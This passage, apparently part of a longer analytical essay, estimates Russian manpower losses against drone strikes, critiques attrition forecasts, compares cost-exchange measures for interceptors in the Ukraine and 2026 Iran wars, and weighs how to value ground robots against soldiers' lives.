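In *The composition of Russian forces in Ukraine*, Kluge (2026) reached a similar range without using death records. Soldiers at the front receive a monthly supplement from the federal budget, 158,000 roubles for mobilised men and 15,000 for contract soldiers. Kluge divided the spending by these rates and found an average of about 667,000 troops in 2024 and 723,000 in 2025. Over the year to mid-2025, the state paid 385,160 signing bonuses, but the number of contract soldiers rose by only 134,072. About 251,000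 contract soldiers had therefore left, or 21,000 a month. Including mobilised men raises the total to at most 27,000 a month. Some of these men deserted, went to prison or moved to other posts, but Kluge thinks most were dead or badly wounded.

Official statements suggest that the Russian force in Ukraine has barely grown. Putin put it at nearly 700,000 in June 2024 and just over 700,000 in June 2026, and in August Ukrainian military intelligence counted 670,000 plus 65,000 in reserve. If the force recruits about 1,000 people a day and doesn't grow, it must be losing about as many. Kuznets's February estimate of at most 600 permanent losses a day is hard to reconcile with these figures, because at that rate the force would have grown by at least 140,000 in a year.

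Russia has been near its break-even point for some time. In *Russian Military Manpower After Two and a Half Years of War*, the Russian analyst Yury Fedorov put permanent losses in 2024 at about 30,000 a month and wrote that they roughly equalled recruitment.

### Applying the break-even formula

Axe (2026), in *Russia Is Losing In Ukraine. Three Numbers Explain Why*, reports that about 25,000 Ukrainian drones kill or maim 2,000 Russians a day. That is 12.5 drones per casualty, so k in the launch equation is 0.08. Kluge's November estimate is about 1,007 recruits a day. The break-even number of launches is therefore

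L = r/k = 1,007 / 0.08 ≈ 12,600 drones a day

Ukraine would be launching about twice as many drones as it needs. The Russian force would shrink by 993 soldiers a day, or roughly 30,000 a month, and would be gone in under two years.

The 25,000 figure roughly equals Ukraine's whole output of FPV drones, so it probably includes many that crews sent against vehicles and equipment. If launches were divided like confirmed hits, only about 30 per cent were aimed at people, or fewer than four per casualty. Brovdi's estimate of $882 in drones per confirmed casualty also implies a lower number, since $882 buys two or three of Zarubin's drones rather than 12. But a force also needs drones for its other targets, so 12.5 drones per casualty is the more useful figure for judging total production.

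A more serious problem is that the formula treats every casualty as permanent. If d is the share of casualties who die and w the share of the wounded who return, the permanent share is 1 − w(1 − d). The leak suggests values for d. Registered deaths are about a third of the General Staff's total at the end of September, and deaths including the missing are nearly half. UNITED24 Media cites Ukrainian statistics that put the share at 60 to 70 per cent. With 2,000 casualties and 1,007 recruits a day, the force changes each day by:

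| Wounded who return | One-third killed | Half killed | 65% killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −993 | −993 | −993 |
| Half | −326 | −493 | −643 |
| Three-quarters | +7 | −243 | −468 |
| All | +340 | +7 | −293 |

The result ranges from a loss of almost 1,000 soldiers a day to a gain of 340 for the same number of casualties. Ukraine also needs more drones when wounded soldiers return. If half the casualties die and half the wounded return, the break-even number of drones rises from 12,600 to 16,800 a day.

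The Russian force stayed about the same size from late January to the end of September, when Ukraine's General Staff claimed about 1,210 Russian losses a day and Russia recruited about 963 people a day. About 80 per cent of the claimed losses must therefore have been permanent. If the same share applied in November, when the General Staff claimed 2,270 losses a day, Russia permanently lost about 1,800 soldiers a day and recruited 1,007. Its force would then have shrunk by around 24,000 that month.

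The 80 per cent in this estimate already corrects for the General Staff's exaggeration if the General Staff always exaggerates by the same factor. The estimate fails if the exaggeration grew in November, which is possible given the gap between the General Staff's figure and the video-confirmed one in October. The last published counts of the Russian force date from August, so nobody outside the two governments can yet check whether the force has begun to shrink.

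Drones don't cause all the casualties. From January to September the ministry's drone count was about 83 per cent of the General Staff's total, and in October about 63 per cent. The remainder includes losses to artillery and mines as well as drone hits that no camera recorded. Suppose other weapons caused 40 per cent of the 2,000 daily casualties. The deficit would stay at 993 a day because total casualties are unchanged, but 25,000 drones would account for only 1,200 casualties, or one for every 21 drones. To offset recruitment with drones alone, Ukraine would have to launch 21,000 a day. If other weapons went on causing 800 casualties a day, about 4,300 drones a day would be enough to offset the remaining recruits.

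Counting only confirmed drone casualties gives a far less dramatic result than Axe's numbers. In October, these casualties averaged 1,113 a day against 1,097 recruits, so recruitment replaced almost all of them even before any of the wounded returned.

CSIS's estimate is also close to break-even. In July it put Russian casualties from all causes at 30,000 to 34,000 a month, against 27,000 recruits. That casualty range is little higher than the figure the ministry attributes to drones alone. If more than about a fifth of those casualties returned to duty, Russia was still replacing its losses in the first half of the year.

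### Two forecasts

In 2026 two analyses used the logic of attrition to reach opposite conclusions. In February the Australian academic Warwick Powell predicted in *Estimating Trajectories in Attritional Warfare* that Ukraine's army would pass a tipping point between May and August and be exhausted three to four months later. The May update, *The attritional war in Ukraine*, moved the tipping point to between July and September. Philip Pilkington and Andrew Collingwood then publicised the model in *Formula developed by long-dead British polymath shows one side nearing defeat*.

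Powell adds everything up in "lethal units", with a soldier worth 1, an armoured vehicle 10 and a shell 0.01. Ukraine's strength U changes each day according to

U(tomorrow) = U(today) + r − βR

where r is Ukraine's replenishment, R is Russia's strength and β is Russia's attrition coefficient. Ukraine starts with about 550,000 units. When it falls to 73 per cent of that, about 400,000, its losses multiply by 2.5, and Powell expects Russian advances of 5 to 10 kilometres a day.

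The forecast depends mainly on the assumption that Russia replenishes its force much faster than Ukraine, which Powell's inputs don't support well. In the update, Russia gains 500 to 800 units a day after losses. At that rate, its force would have grown by at least 180,000 in a year unless nearly all of these units were vehicles and shells, but it stayed at about 700,000. For Ukraine, Powell lists 5,000 to 10,000 recruits a month, describes this as "net ~0 due to losses", and sets r close to zero. The equation then subtracts Ukraine's losses again, so it appears to count them twice. Powell writes that 100 extra units a day would delay the tipping point by 30 to 60 days. Including Ukraine's recruits, about 170 to 330 a day, would therefore delay it by roughly two to six months.

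Another difficulty is that the February model had the collapse begin at 400,000 units, and in May Powell put Ukraine's strength at 320,000 to 380,000, already below that threshold.

Powell also held the coefficients constant and listed a surge in drones among the events the model leaves out. Boserup, in *When War Becomes Arithmetic*, objected that Ukraine's innovations had repeatedly changed what earlier forecasts treated as fixed. Pilkington and Collingwood wrote that Ukraine would pass the point of no return by early winter unless the model had vastly underestimated the influence of drones.

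RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (July 2026), a commentary by Gian Gentile and Andrew Radin, argues that attrition has turned in Ukraine's favour. It describes Fedorov's goal of 50,000 Russian losses a month, a second goal of 200 Russians killed for each square kilometre Russia seizes, and the strikes on Russian oil and gas. The commentary assumes that Ukraine can keep inflicting losses at this rate and that they will eventually break the Russian army or the Russian government's will to fight. It supports this mainly with historical examples, citing the Union's wearing down of the Confederacy in the American Civil War and the German army's collapse in 1918 after four years of attrition.

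Gentile and Radin are cautious about the second half of that assumption. They see signs of unrest in Russia, but write that more than 300 deaths a day have produced little effective opposition. They give no date and do not calculate replacements, so their forecast is much harder to refute than Powell's.

By December the front had hardly moved. Axe cites one mapper who found that Russia had made a net gain of six square miles (about 16 square kilometres) since August. He also cites the Black Bird Group, which found that Russia had lost 100 square miles in three months. The mapper wrote that Russia's October offensive had achieved none of its major operational objectives. Earlier, the capture of Pokrovsk had led to no wider Russian advance, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*.

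These results count heavily against Powell's timetable. Peter Turchin's *War in Ukraine VII* uses a different attrition model, in which Ukraine's army could collapse at any time up to February 2027, so that forecast remains open. The state of the front is consistent with the RAND commentary, but it also fits Bellany's stable stalemate, in which both sides replace their heavy losses. A Russian collapse would be stronger evidence for the commentary, but none had occurred by early December.

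### Ukraine's own shortage

Powell's description of Ukraine's manpower problems is better supported than the forecast based on it. The update lists understrength brigades, soldiers absent without leave, missed recruitment targets and efforts to lower the age of compulsory mobilisation. The mapper Axe cites judged that Ukraine had held the line, but also wrote that Ukraine entered the autumn short of men and equipment.

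Ukraine may also struggle to replace its losses, even on favourable assumptions. According to *Putin struggles to replenish huge troop losses* (Cole, 2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Russia suffers six to eight times as many casualties as Ukraine. At that ratio, Ukraine's claim of a record 68,104 Russian losses in November implies 8,500 to 11,400 Ukrainian casualties that month. Powell puts Ukrainian recruitment at 5,000 to 10,000 a month, so Ukraine might have needed many of its wounded to return just to maintain its numbers. Powell's figures are uncertain, and higher recruitment would change this result.

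Western estimates in Powell's data put Ukrainian casualties higher, at 500 to 700 a day, or about 15,000 to 21,000 a month. If half of those casualties were permanent, Ukraine would lose 7,500 to 10,500 soldiers a month, which equals or exceeds most of the recruitment range.

Population matters over a longer period. Russia has about three times as many people as Ukraine, so the two countries lose the same share of their population when Russia loses three soldiers for each Ukrainian soldier. The CIA's ratio is well above that, but CSIS's upper estimates of deaths up to the end of 2025 give only 2.3 to one. The leak suggests that the estimate of Russian deaths was too low, but it contains nothing about Ukrainian deaths.

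Powell, by contrast, sees recent exchanges of bodies as a sign of very high Ukrainian losses, because Ukraine received 25 to 35 bodies for each one that Russia received. But that ratio depends on which side advanced as well as on how many died on each side. An army that advances, even slowly, ends up holding the ground where the dead of both sides lie, so it can recover its own dead without an exchange and has more of the enemy's to hand over.

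The drone forces add to the shortage of people in other units. Brovdi wants them to grow from 2.5 to 5 per cent of the Ukrainian military, which would take more people from those units unless total recruitment rises. Russia has had the same problem. Its elite drone organisation, Rubikon, had lost much of its effectiveness by early 2026, after Ukraine began hunting its operators. The Institute for the Study of War adds that rapid expansion is probably lowering the quality of Rubikon's training and recruits.

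### How a shrinking army keeps fighting

If the Russian force did shrink by 24,000 in November, it still had well over 600,000 soldiers. At that rate, it would take about 21 months to fall from 700,000 to 190,000, the size of the 2022 invasion force. The infantry would run short sooner, because it suffers most of the losses, while drivers, mechanics and headquarters staff make up much of the total. Russia also has several ways to slow the decline.

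It has relied mainly on money. The average regional signing bonus reached 1.68 million roubles (about $20,000) on 1 December, 31 per cent more than a year earlier. Kluge finds that regional spending on recruitment rose by 28 per cent while the number of contracts fell by 12 per cent, so each recruit cost the regions about 45 per cent more. Total recruitment spending for 2026, including federal and other payments, will exceed 1 trillion roubles, or around $34,000 per recruit.

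Regions find the money by cutting other spending. Volgograd cancelled a youth festival while raising its bonus to 3.4 million roubles, and Bashkortostan cut its payment to the families of dead soldiers from 2 million roubles to 100,000. Some officials also pay other people to find recruits. Meduza's *Russia's regions keep raising and slashing bonuses for signing up to fight* (2026) reports that officials in Nizhny Tagil paid 400,000 roubles for each signed contract, and that a prosecutor said criminal groups including police officers were chasing the fees.

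Coercion brings in more recruits. The Insider describes growing use of pressure and deception, and recruitment campaigns in at least 83 universities. Russia also enlists prisoners and foreigners. The death counts Kuznets used leave out the foreigners, so their losses are harder to see in the data and do the state less political damage.

Mobilisation is Russia's largest reserve of soldiers. Putin has not ordered a new round, but he never formally cancelled the partial mobilisation of 2022. Another 300,000 men, as many as in 2022, would cover a deficit of 24,000 a month for about a year. Kuznets doubts that this would help much, because the army lacks trained officers and equipment for them, and thinks it would make sense only if paid recruitment collapses. The new drone branch worsens the shortage of skilled people by drawing motivated recruits away from the infantry, because it offers a discharge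 after one year while other contracts run until the end of the war.

An army can also change how it fights. CSIS reports that Russia increasingly sends small groups to slip between Ukrainian positions. These give drones fewer targets at a time, although Russian losses remained high and territorial gains were small. Russia could reduce its losses further by attacking less often, because many of its soldiers die while crossing ground that drones watch. If fewer assaults halved k, the same 25,000 drones would cause 1,000 casualties a day, about as many as Russia recruits. The army would then stop shrinking, but it would have to give up most of its attempts to advance.

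## The cost-exchange ratio and what it leaves out

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to make it, so a ratio above 1 means that the defender spends more. CSIS assumes that a Shahed drone costs $35,000, almost the same as the roughly $34,000 Russia spends to recruit a soldier. Stopping a Shahed can cost far more or far less, depending on what the defender fires at it.

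News reports often use a simpler figure, the price of one interceptor divided by the price of one drone. This equals the cost-exchange ratio only if the defender fires one interceptor at each drone. If the defender fires two, the cost-exchange ratio is twice the simpler figure.

### Four measures of one raid

Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones at targets that people have chosen. Each drone costs $35,000, for a total of $3.5 million. The defender's crews fire one $500,000 missile at each drone, which costs $50 million. The missiles stop 90 drones, and the other 10 each hit a target.

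An interceptor costs about 14 times as much as a drone (500,000 / 35,000), so by this measure the defender is doing badly.

The cost per target hit, $350,000 here, is the attacker's spending divided by the number of targets it hits. To judge whether that is high, we have to compare it with something, such as the damage per hit or the cost of hitting the same target with another weapon. If the average hit does $200,000 of damage, the attacker has spent $3.5 million on ten hits that did $2 million of damage.

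Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, proposed a different test in a speech in February 1985, when Reagan wanted to build defences against Soviet missiles. Nitze argued that adding to the defence had to cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome it, because otherwise the Soviet Union would have a reason to build more missiles. The test compares only the cost of each side's next purchase. Suppose the defender in the example can now buy interceptor drones at $5,000 each, needs an average of two to stop each attacking drone, and spends another $10,000 per attacking drone on extra radar and crew time. Stopping one more attacking drone then costs $20,000, which is less than the $35,000 the attacker pays for it, so the defence passes.

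Each side's cost can also be expressed as a share of its budget. If the attacker has a military budget of $5 billion a year and the defender has $50 billion, the raid costs the attacker 0.07 per cent of its annual budget and the defender 0.1 per cent.

| Measure | Attacker | Defender | Who is better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one weapon | $35,000 | $500,000 | Attacker |
| Cost of the raid against damage done | $3.5 million | $2 million | Defender |
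| Cost of the next unit | $35,000 | $20,000 | Defender |
| Share of annual budget | 0.07% | 0.1% | Attacker |

The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. If the ten drones had hit transformers worth $2 million each, the attacker would have destroyed $20 million of property for $3.5 million. If the defender's budget were $100 billion, the raid would have cost the defender a smaller share of its budget than it cost the attacker.

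The cost-exchange ratio should price each weapon the defender fires at what its replacement will cost, which may differ from what the defender paid for the original. Semler (2026), in *US spends $2.1 billion a day on the Iran War*, gives the example of the SM-2, a ship-launched interceptor that cost $1.1 million in 2011. The American military no longer buys SM-2s and replaces them with SM-6s, which cost $5.3 million each. Replacing 50 SM-2s therefore costs $265 million, but the Pentagon's accounts record closer to $55 million.

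None of the four measures includes the number of interceptors the defender has left. If the defender had 120 interceptors before the raid, it now has 20 and may be unable to stop the next raid, whatever its budget.

### What Russia pays for each target

CSIS calculated the cost per target instead of a cost-exchange ratio for Russia's long-range strikes on Ukraine because its data were not specific enough for the ratio. Ukraine stops Shahed drones with missiles, heavy machine guns and false satellite navigation signals, which cost very different amounts.

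The data came from the Ukrainian air force's social media posts, which Petro Ivaniuk had compiled and which CSIS analysed with a team at the University of Texas. They cover 28 September 2022 to 28 December 2024, when Russia launched more than 14,700 one-way attack drones. People had chosen these drones' targets before launch. Around 90 per cent of the Shaheds failed to reach a target, either because Ukraine intercepted them or for some other reason. The calculation is

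cost per target struck = price of one weapon / share that reach a target

which gives $35,000 / 0.10 = $350,000. Russia's missiles got through far more often, including 94.6 per cent of its Kh-22 cruise missiles. But they are so expensive that the Kh-22, which may be the most cost-effective of them, still cost around $1 million per target. The Shahed was therefore about a third of the price per target, even though it failed nine times out of ten.

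The result is sensitive to both inputs. A British analyst who inspected the parts of a captured Shahed in 2022 estimated its price at up to $80,000.

| Price of a Shahed | 5% reach a target | 10% reach a target | 20% reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| $35,000 | $700,000 | $350,000 | $175,000 |
| $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| $80,000 | $1,600,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |

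The Shahed is cheaper per target than the Kh-22 at every price in the table if its success rate is 10 per cent, but at 5 per cent it loses this advantage once its price reaches $50,000.

CSIS priced every drone as a Shahed because the data do not separate decoys from armed drones, so the true cost could be lower. Suppose half of 100 drones were decoys costing $5,000 each, and ten of the armed drones hit a target. The raid would cost $2 million, or $200,000 per target hit, instead of $3.5 million.

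A Shahed may also do much less damage to its target than a missile would. CSIS gives payloads of 50 kilograms for the Shahed and about 1,000 kilograms for the Kh-22, so delivering a kilogram costs about $7,000 by Shahed and $1,000 by Kh-22. The Shahed is the better buy if 50 kilograms is enough, as CSIS believes it is for many targets. The cost per target also omits that Shaheds keep air defence teams busy while missiles fly past, and that they send millions of people to shelters at night.

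The CSIS analysis puts the loss from using an interceptor that costs slightly over $1 million against a Shahed at more than $600,000, apparently by subtracting the $350,000 per target from the interceptor's price. This step is questionable because $350,000 pays for ten Shaheds, and one interceptor stops at most one. The interceptor costs over $965,000 more than a single drone, but the shot may not lose any value when compared with what the drone would have hit.

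The figure of $350,000 is also out of date. At the 95 per cent interception rate that Ukraine reached in May 2026, Russia paid about $700,000 for each $35,000 drone that got through. In September, when 45 per cent of jet drones got through, a jet drone could have cost up to nine times as much as an older drone without raising the cost per drone that got through. At the 80 per cent interception rate Ukraine reported in December, it could cost only four times as much. Jet drones cost several times as much as the older ones, so they may no longer save Russia money.

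### Interceptors in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire on 8 April ended the first phase, but it had collapsed by July. Most of Iran's drones flew programmed routes to targets that people had chosen, and human crews operated the defences against them.

Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*. After a week, its drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and its ballistic missile launches by 90 per cent. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, testified in May that the United States and its partners had intercepted more than 6,000 drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion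 So Far, Pentagon Says* reports that the American military put its own interceptions at more than 1,700 drones and missiles, so its partners apparently made most of the rest.

These totals leave out the weapons that got through, so they are not interception rates. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes the rates only as "high—though not perfect". Roll Call's *Iran war has cost $38 billion and counting, CBO says* (2026) reports the Pentagon inspector general's finding that enough weapons got through to damage or destroy hundreds of American military buildings and other structures in eight countries. Official counts of successful interceptions also deserve some caution, as Inkstick's *Behind the Persistent Myth of the US Army's Patriot Missiles* (2026) argues that the Patriot has been failing for years.

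Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the price of the newest Patriot interceptor as $3.9 million, which is 78 to 195 times the price of a drone that costs $20,000 to $50,000. According to CSIS, American forces used Patriots against cheap drones only in exceptional cases, though the Gulf states may have done so early in the war. The ratio, which makes drone defence look hopeless, therefore rarely applied to American forces. The United States and the Gulf states didn't have enough cheap interceptors, so they relied on air-to-air missiles and on guns fired from helicopters and aeroplanes.

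| Interceptor | Price | Ratio to a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot (newest version) | $3.9 million | 111 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | 29 |
| Sidewinder air-to-air missile | $447,000 | 13 |
| Interceptor drone | $1,000–5,000 | 0.03–0.14 |

Air-to-air missiles cost many times more than the drones they target. A burst of gunfire from an aircraft may cost less than the drone it destroys, but the price ratio leaves out the aircraft's fuel, maintenance and crew.

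Patriots were mainly for ballistic missiles, and crews may fire more than one at each. Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology* lists how many interceptors were used per missile in past cases. In the June 2025 war, defenders used 361 interceptors for 339 Iranian missiles, or about 1.1 each. But at al-Udeid air base, American forces fired 30 Patriots to shoot down 13 missiles, even though Iran had warned that they were coming. Against Yemen's Iran-backed Houthi movement, the average was two. For 2026, the article assumes 1.7 interceptors per missile. If all the interceptors were new Patriots, engaging each missile would cost about $6.6 million.

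### Running out of money and running out of interceptors

The Pentagon does not publish its missile stocks, so outside estimates rely on budget documents and leaks. The most detailed estimates come from CSIS and include figures for THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), which intercepts ballistic missiles at longer range and higher altitude than the Patriot. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports CSIS's stock figures for July, and CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* gives output figures and rebuilding times.

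| | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Stock before the war | 2,330 | 452 |
| Stock in late July | 759–827 | 234–278 |
| Output per year | about 650 | 96 |
| Planned output per year | 2,000 | 400 |
| Return to pre-war stock | three years or more | end of 2029 |

The United States had therefore used about two-thirds of its Patriots and almost half of its THAAD interceptors by late July, mostly before the ceasefire. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) reports that the Patriot stock had already fallen by 55 per cent in April, and cites an American official who said the figures roughly reflected estimated rates of use.

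The Congressional Research Service cites officials who estimated that about 1,700 Patriot and 200 THAAD interceptors had been used by August. The THAAD figure fits CSIS's estimate, but the Patriot figure is 130 to 200 higher than CSIS's July stock implies. It may include missiles fired after July or some of the older PAC-2 missiles, which CSIS leaves out.

CNN's report that the United States had used nearly 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors is harder to reconcile with the other figures. If 200 interceptors were 80 per cent of the stock, the United States would have started with only 250. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the CNN report "NOT TRUE", according to Stars and Stripes reporter Svan (2026). The pre-war stock is itself an estimate, and early in the war CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* had put the Patriot figure at about 2,000.

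Funding new interceptors is easier than getting them quickly. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the direct cost of the war at $38 billion through July. It estimated that replacing the missile defence interceptors would cost $13.1 billion, less than 1 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget requested for 2027. Yet the CBO expects rebuilding the stock to take at least five years, even with faster purchasing. CSIS also concludes that the problem is now time rather than money.

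Spending also fell quickly as the war went on. CSIS put the cost at $11.3 billion after six days and $16.5 billion after 12, so the second six days cost less than half as much as the first. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* attributes the early peak to expensive missiles for both attack and defence. Money was still limited. According to Roll Call, the Pentagon moved funds out of training and maintenance to pay for operations.

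The gap between use and production was much wider. If American forces used 1,060 to 1,430 Patriots in the first 39 days, as Small Wars Journal reports, they fired 27 to 37 a day. At 650 a year, the factory makes fewer than two a day, and about half of those go to other countries. American forces therefore used Patriots at least 15 times as fast as the factory made them. At that rate of use, the roughly 800 Patriots left in July would last three to four weeks. *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (Myre and Bowman, 2026) describes the same problem in both wars, where Russia and Iran fire far faster than factories can build Patriots.

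At current output, replacing the roughly 1,540 missing Patriots would take 4.7 years if the United States kept half of the missiles produced and 2.4 years if it kept all of them. At the planned rate of 2,000 a year, it would take about nine months. But Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, does not expect to reach that rate until 2030, and new orders take about three years from contract to first delivery. The Army has requested 3,203 Patriots for 2027, and CSIS expects the first to arrive in May 2029. Extra money in 2026 therefore buys very little protection before May 2029.

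Much of the delay arose because the United States bought an average of only 225 Patriot missiles a year over the previous decade, which gave manufacturers little reason to build larger factories. *DOD Munitions*, a November 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the Pentagon still had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what its forces need.

As stocks fall, crews may have to fire fewer interceptors at each missile. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success and 400 ballistic missiles arrive over several weeks. Firing two at each missile uses 800 interceptors and lets about 16 missiles through. Firing one at each uses 400 interceptors but lets about 80 through. If crews have time to see whether the first shot missed before firing again, they use only about 480 interceptors and still let about 16 missiles through. This last method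 is the best, but a ballistic missile may arrive too quickly for a second shot.

### What an interceptor protects

CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, by Wes Rumbaugh, argues that comparing the prices of the two weapons is misleading. It responds to news reports about American ships in the Red Sea that fired $2 million missiles at $2,000 Houthi drones, a price ratio of 1,000. Rumbaugh answers that a commander has to consider what the drone might hit. A shot is worth its price if

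chance of a hit × chance that the interceptor prevents it × damage > price of the interceptor

Suppose an incoming missile has a 50 per cent chance of hitting a ship and would do $200 million of damage if it did, and an interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. Firing the interceptor prevents an expected $80 million of damage, which is 40 times its $2 million price. This calculation does not include what the attacker paid for the missile. If the target were an empty warehouse worth $1 million, the same shot would prevent an expected $400,000 of damage and would not be worth its price.

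Cheaper defenses can also carry more risk. In Rumbaugh's example, the destroyer USS Gravely used its rapid-fire gun against an anti-ship missile. The ammunition probably cost less than the missile, but the missile came within a mile of the crew and a ship worth about $2 billion. Short-range weapons can't protect merchant ships spread over a wide area. A warship also has to use whatever it loaded in port, so a captain who expects ballistic missiles will carry expensive interceptors and may then have to fire one at a drone.

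Air defence also has value when it does not fire, because it keeps enemy aircraft away. A count of interceptors fired and drones stopped omits this value, but the American campaign against Iran gives a rough idea of its size. The JASSM, a stealthy long-range missile, carries 1,000 pounds and costs $2.6 million, according to CSIS. A guided bomb delivers the same weight for under $100,000, but the aircraft has to fly much closer. American forces relied heavily on long-range missiles at first and switched mainly to cheaper weapons after destroying Iran's air defences. If those defences had survived, each strike made with a guided bomb could have required a missile instead, at an extra cost of about $2.5 million, or $2.5 billion for 1,000 strikes.

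Rumbaugh's objection shows that the simple price ratio is not a good reason to hold fire. But it applies to single shots, and a series of justified shots can still exhaust the stock. Suppose a defender has 800 interceptors, receives one more each day and fires 30 a day. Each shot is justified because it prevents damage worth ten times the interceptor's price. After about four weeks, though, the defender can fire only the one interceptor that arrives each day, and nearly all the attacking weapons get through.

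Rumbaugh accepts that the United States can't afford to "play catch" with every Houthi missile over the long term, and writes that air defences give it time to find another way to end the threat. Their value then depends on whether the defender uses that time to reduce the number of attacks, for example by striking launchers or negotiating.

In the first four days of the Iran war, Iran launched about 125 ballistic missiles a day. At 1.7 interceptors per missile, stopping them would have taken about 210 interceptors a day, enough to use up the entire American stock of Patriots in 11 days. The defence lasted because Iranian launches fell by 90 per cent within a week, and because other types of interceptor and other countries also stopped some of the missiles.

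The value of each interceptor also rises as the stock shrinks. Firing one costs only its price if the defender can replace it immediately, but if a replacement takes three years, the defender also loses whatever the interceptor could have protected during that time. A defender should not fire a $2 million interceptor at a drone threatening a $5 million building if that interceptor would later save an $80 million ship, even though stopping the drone is worth more than the interceptor's price. It would be much better to stop the drone with something cheaper.

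### What cheap interceptors change

Interceptor drones reverse the price ratio because they cost only $1,000 to $5,000 each. Seven of the most expensive ones cost as much as one $35,000 Shahed. If a defender needs an average of three of these per Shahed, it spends $15,000 and the cost-exchange ratio is 0.43. The defender must also pay for crews, radars and flights that find no target, and these costs can be considerable over a large country.

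Interceptor drones would have saved a lot of money in the Iran war. Stopping 6,000 drones with one AMRAAM each would cost about $6.2 billion, while using three $5,000 interceptor drones against each one would cost $90 million. The real saving would have been smaller, because guns and other weapons stopped many of the drones. Factories can also build interceptor drones much faster than missiles, so the existing stock matters less.

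American forces had some cheap ways to shoot down drones, but too few of them. CSIS lists guided rockets, the Coyote and Roadrunner interceptor drones, and a radar-controlled gun whose falling shells can endanger people in populated areas. The United States has also copied the Shahed as the LUCAS, which costs $35,000 and flies roughly 500 miles, so its opponents could face the same unfavourable cost ratio. But it did not have enough to match the number of drones Iran was launching.

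Interceptor drones work only against targets they can catch. Russia's jet-powered Geran drones outran older interceptors, and faster ones are likely to cost more. Against ballistic missiles, which fly many times faster than any drone, CSIS finds no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Standard Missiles.

This limits the savings in a mixed attack. Suppose an attacker sends 90 Shaheds and ten ballistic missiles. The defender spends $1.35 million on the Shaheds, using three interceptor drones per Shahed, and $66.3 million on the ballistic missiles, using 1.7 Patriots per missile. The ballistic missiles are a tenth of the attacker's weapons but account for 98 per cent of the defender's costs, so making interceptor drones even cheaper would save almost nothing. The interceptor drones easily pass Nitze's test against the Shaheds, but the Patriots would pass only if each ballistic missile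 cost the attacker more than $6.6 million.

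## Ground robots in place of soldiers: comparing lost machines with lost lives

An analyst can compare an interceptor with a drone by price, but a destroyed robot and a dead soldier have no common unit. Analysts using Lanchester's equations avoid this problem by rating robots and soldiers by how much of the enemy each can destroy. Those ratings may be enough to predict who wins, but a commander deciding how many robots to risk for one person also needs an exchange rate between machines and lives.

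Ukrainian commanders now decide daily whether to send a ground robot in place of a soldier. People drive nearly all of Ukraine's ground robots by remote control, mostly to carry supplies and bring back the wounded.

### Three ways of pricing a soldier

The simplest way to price a soldier is by what the state pays to recruit one, about $34,000 in Russia in 2026. That is roughly the price of one MAUL, a Ukrainian robot for evacuating the wounded, which costs $23,765 to $35,648 (Haladei, 2025, *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike*).

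The cost of recruiting a soldier reflects how hard it is to get someone into the army, not what anyone loses when that person dies. The cost falls as a state becomes more coercive, so a conscript who receives no bonus would be valued at almost nothing. It also gives a three-year veteran the same military value as a new recruit.

Including the payment to a dead soldier's family greatly changes the cost comparison. In 2022 Ukraine set this payment at 15 million hryvnias, or about $350,000 at the current rate, enough for 10 to 15 MAUL robots. By contrast, Bashkortostan's regional payment of 100,000 roubles is about a tenth of the price of a Termit supply robot.

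*The architecture of the future battlefield* (2025), published by the Ukrainian military news outlet ArmyInform, describes a Russian infantryman near Toretsk who walked ahead of a robot while its operator followed behind. An explosion killed the infantryman and left the robot intact. The article presents this as proof of how Russia values its soldiers, but one incident reported by the opposing side is weak evidence for that. Still, if we value a soldier only at what it costs to recruit him, we have no reason to object to using him to protect a more expensive robot.

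A second way to compare the losses is by how long each takes to replace. Suppose training a new soldier takes 60 days and a new robot arrives in seven. If both do the same amount of work, the army loses as many working days with one soldier as with eight or nine robots. For Ukraine the difference may be much larger, because it may not be recruiting enough people to replace its losses. Defense Magazine's *A Front Line Without Infantry* describes the loss of a supply robot as painful but acceptable, and a trained soldier as irreplaceable.

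This measure comes closer to what a commander notices, but it counts a loss as over once a replacement arrives. The replacement may be much less experienced, and the soldier's family bears the loss permanently. The measure also gives almost no value to a soldier too badly wounded to fight again.

The third way is to use the value that governments place on a life saved when they decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost. Economists estimate this value from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation has used a value of about $13 million in recent years, enough to buy more than 350 MAULs.

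These values reflect small risks that people accept in peacetime, whereas an infantryman faces a large risk under orders. They are also higher in rich countries, so a Ukrainian's life would count for less than an American's. They also give a cook and a skilled drone pilot the same military value.

An army also can't immediately turn $13 million into 350 robots. If a unit has only ten, the most serious consequence of losing one is that it can't bring out other wounded soldiers. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands NC13, a Ukrainian unit of armed ground robots, calls an infantryman's life "priceless" in TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare*. Treating life as priceless is a sensible rule for choosing between a robot and a person, but it doesn't help a commander with one robot left decide which of two wounded soldiers to send it to.

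### Missions in 2026

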